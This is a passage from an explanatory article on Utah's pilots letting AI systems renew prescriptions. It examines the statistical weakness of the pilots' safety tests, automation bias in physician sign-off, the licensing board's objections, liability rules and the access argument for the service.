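It is a much weaker test of rare, serious errors. The table gives upper limits at 95% confidence, using the 3/*n* rule for the last two rows.

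| Result | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 disagreements in 250 requests | 3.6% |
| 9 disagreements in 1,000 requests | 1.6% |
| No serious harm in 250 requests | 1.2% |
| No serious harm in 1,250 requests | 0.24% |

A company could thus pass both of Legion's tests without any serious injuries and still have a system that seriously harms about one patient in 400. At 10,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean serious harm to 24 people a year. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 renewals with no serious harm, and someone would have to check what happened to those patients.

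So far, most of the evidence on harm comes from people reporting it. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic also rated the risk in cases where its physicians and the AI disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". This is mildly reassuring, but slow harm can easily go unreported, and a physician had approved every renewal in phase one.

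The requirement that Nolla miss no hard stops is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose Nolla handles 300 patients and 30 of them have a condition that should stop the AI. Only those 30 test the rule, and even if the AI stops for all of them, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. Before treating anyone, Nolla could learn far more by running several hundred invented patients through the system, each with a pregnancy or another reason to stop.

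### Why agreement can mislead

Physicians agree with an AI more often when they stop checking its recommendations. Suppose 3% of the renewals an AI recommends are wrong. If physicians caught every error and raised no false alarms, the system would have the 13% chance of passing Legion's first test given above. If they caught only a third of the errors, about the share that physicians caught in Biro's simulation of patient messages, they would object to 1% of renewals. The system would then have an 89% chance of passing, so automation bias would make a bad system nearly seven times as likely to move past sign-off.

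The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued in a letter to Utah's Medical Licensing Board that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. It said evaluators should also check whether the tool misses clinically important problems, and it warned of automation bias.

Doctronic's results come from the judgements of physicians it employs. They may be conscientious, but Doctronic has good reason to want sign-off to end, because it charges $4 a renewal, which would not pay for much of a physician's time. Utah has begun an independent evaluation, and the state's undated slides for the Medical Licensing Board, *Healthcare AI*, list outside validation of the reported data among the improvements to the pilot.

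According to the same slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible comparison, since no AI could agree with two doctors who disagree with each other. But it can't reveal mistakes that the doctors and the AI share, and the pilot's design makes one kind likely. The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient didn't mention a new kidney disease and the AI and the physicians all approved the renewal, the case would count as a success.

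The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses this problem. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, while a full medical record also has laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the full record or offer a free video appointment before renewing any prescription. It chose a softer rule, under which Doctronic must recommend one or the other on the patient's first or second visit and record the reason if the patient declines.

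The office's defence is partly that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber, and a busy clinic may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. This is a fair point about what the AI should be compared with. The memorandum also concedes that a missing record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

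The office also argues, less convincingly, that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum discusses tests for two listed drugs. It mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug, and proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. For some blood thinners, it proposes questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that. These precautions are sensible, and they amount to keeping some sign-off for the drugs where an error would do the most harm.

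The patient's own doctor might notice a problem that the Surescripts record doesn't show. But Doctronic doesn't tell the original prescriber about a renewal and leaves that to the patient, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). It does send the renewal to Surescripts, where the doctor could find it.

A better test would take a random sample of renewals that the AI recommended and have physicians outside the company decide each one from the patient's full record, without seeing the AI's recommendation. A few hundred such cases would show how often the AI and Doctronic's physicians miss the same thing. The company could also add deliberate errors to the phase-one queue and measure how many its physicians catch.

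### The dispute over the pilot

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office on 20 April asking for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to reconsider the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps getting refills without that reassessment can spend years on the wrong treatment.

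State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), Doctronic also cited physicians' oversight of every prescription in the first phase.

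This answer dealt with phase one and was a good reason not to suspend the pilot that week. It did not settle whether the AI should ever send renewals without a physician's approval, which is what the pilot is for. The state promised only that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety first, and the signed agreement set no numerical standard for that. The Board's complaint about being left out has had some effect, since the office and the Board have set up a joint working group, which now also discusses new proposals before they are approved.

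The American Medical Association objected as soon as the pilot became public. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, because medicine involves judgement, context and accountability. Becker's reported two more specific worries, that people with addictions might manipulate the system and that the AI might miss subtle signs or interactions that a physician would catch. The ban on controlled substances reduces the first risk. The pilot could measure the second, though physicians' own catch rates suggest that they might not do well in the comparison.

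Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, has focused on who pays when something goes wrong. In a commentary described by TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to rule on it.

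The state has tried to close some of the gaps. Its agreements leave patients free to sue and require companies to insure themselves against AI-related malpractice or show that they can cover it. The office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

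A physician's name still appears on every prescription. But under Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI handled, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The patient can still sue that physician for malpractice, but the state has given up one of its ways to make the physician pay attention. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that settling responsibility beforehand is an advantage because clinicians can then take part without risking their licences. Few physicians would otherwise lend their names to the pilot. In phases two and three, though, the named physician will often not have read the case.

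Mello also worries about scope creep, in which a company substantially changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. This could happen in Utah, where Doctronic hopes to add some injected drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. The director of the AI office can approve written changes to the proposal after consulting the licensing division, without a Medical Board vote. The office has also used this power to tighten the phase-one test. The state now lists Mello among its outside advisers on healthcare AI, and new proposals will have to go through third-party evaluators.

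### The case from access

Supporters of the pilot argue that people also die from missing their medicine. The office cites estimates that not taking prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Someone without a doctor may wait weeks for an appointment to renew a drug she has taken for years.

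The service could prevent only a small part of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, another of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, which includes people who can't afford the drug. If his figure is right, that would be about 37,500 deaths a year nationally and, since Utah has roughly 1% of the country's people, about 375 there. A $4 renewal service might prevent some of these. Early in the pilot, the AI office said it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

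The argument also supports the service better than it supports ending sign-off. A patient in phase one already gets her renewal without an appointment, at any hour, through an interview that may be more thorough than her clinic's. Phase two would save her only the time the physician takes to approve it. An hour's wait would make almost no difference to her, but a three-day wait could hurt her if she has run out of tablets, so the state should publish how long approval takes. Sign-off will matter more to access if the service handles more renewals than its physicians can review, or if paying them raises the price.

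### Where the pilots stand and what would bring sign-off back

Doctronic was still in phase one in August 2026, so its results don't yet cover unsupervised renewals. The last signature on its agreement is dated 24 October 2025, so the first 12 months ended in late October 2026. On 24 October the state's FAQ still said that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy would decide whether the pilot continued, so it is unclear whether Utah has extended it. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, although the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* now says that companies may have two. Without an extension, the ordinary rules apply again and Doctronic's AI can't authorise renewals.

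The FAQ lists Legion and August AI among the refill pilots but does not give either pilot's current phase. Nolla won approval only in October 2026 and must begin with two physicians approving every prescription.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. If the agency changed its mind, it could stop even a pilot that met all of the state's benchmarks.

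In Nolla's pilot, the company must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses the AI's independent prescribing, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. The state says this rule applies to the pilots that diagnose and treat, which also include a physical-therapy service from Expect Fitness.

Doctronic's agreement has no trigger that automatically moves the company back from sampling to sign-off. A missed benchmark stops a company from advancing, and if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem. The office can also end the agreement at any time for any reason. But officials would have to decide after each incident whether it was serious enough to act on, as New York's did with the MyCity chatbot, while the AI kept sending renewals.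 Utah could avoid this by writing a trigger for each medication group. One dangerous renewal of a blood thinner would then require physicians to sign off on all blood thinner renewals from the same day, while renewals of hay-fever tablets continued as before.
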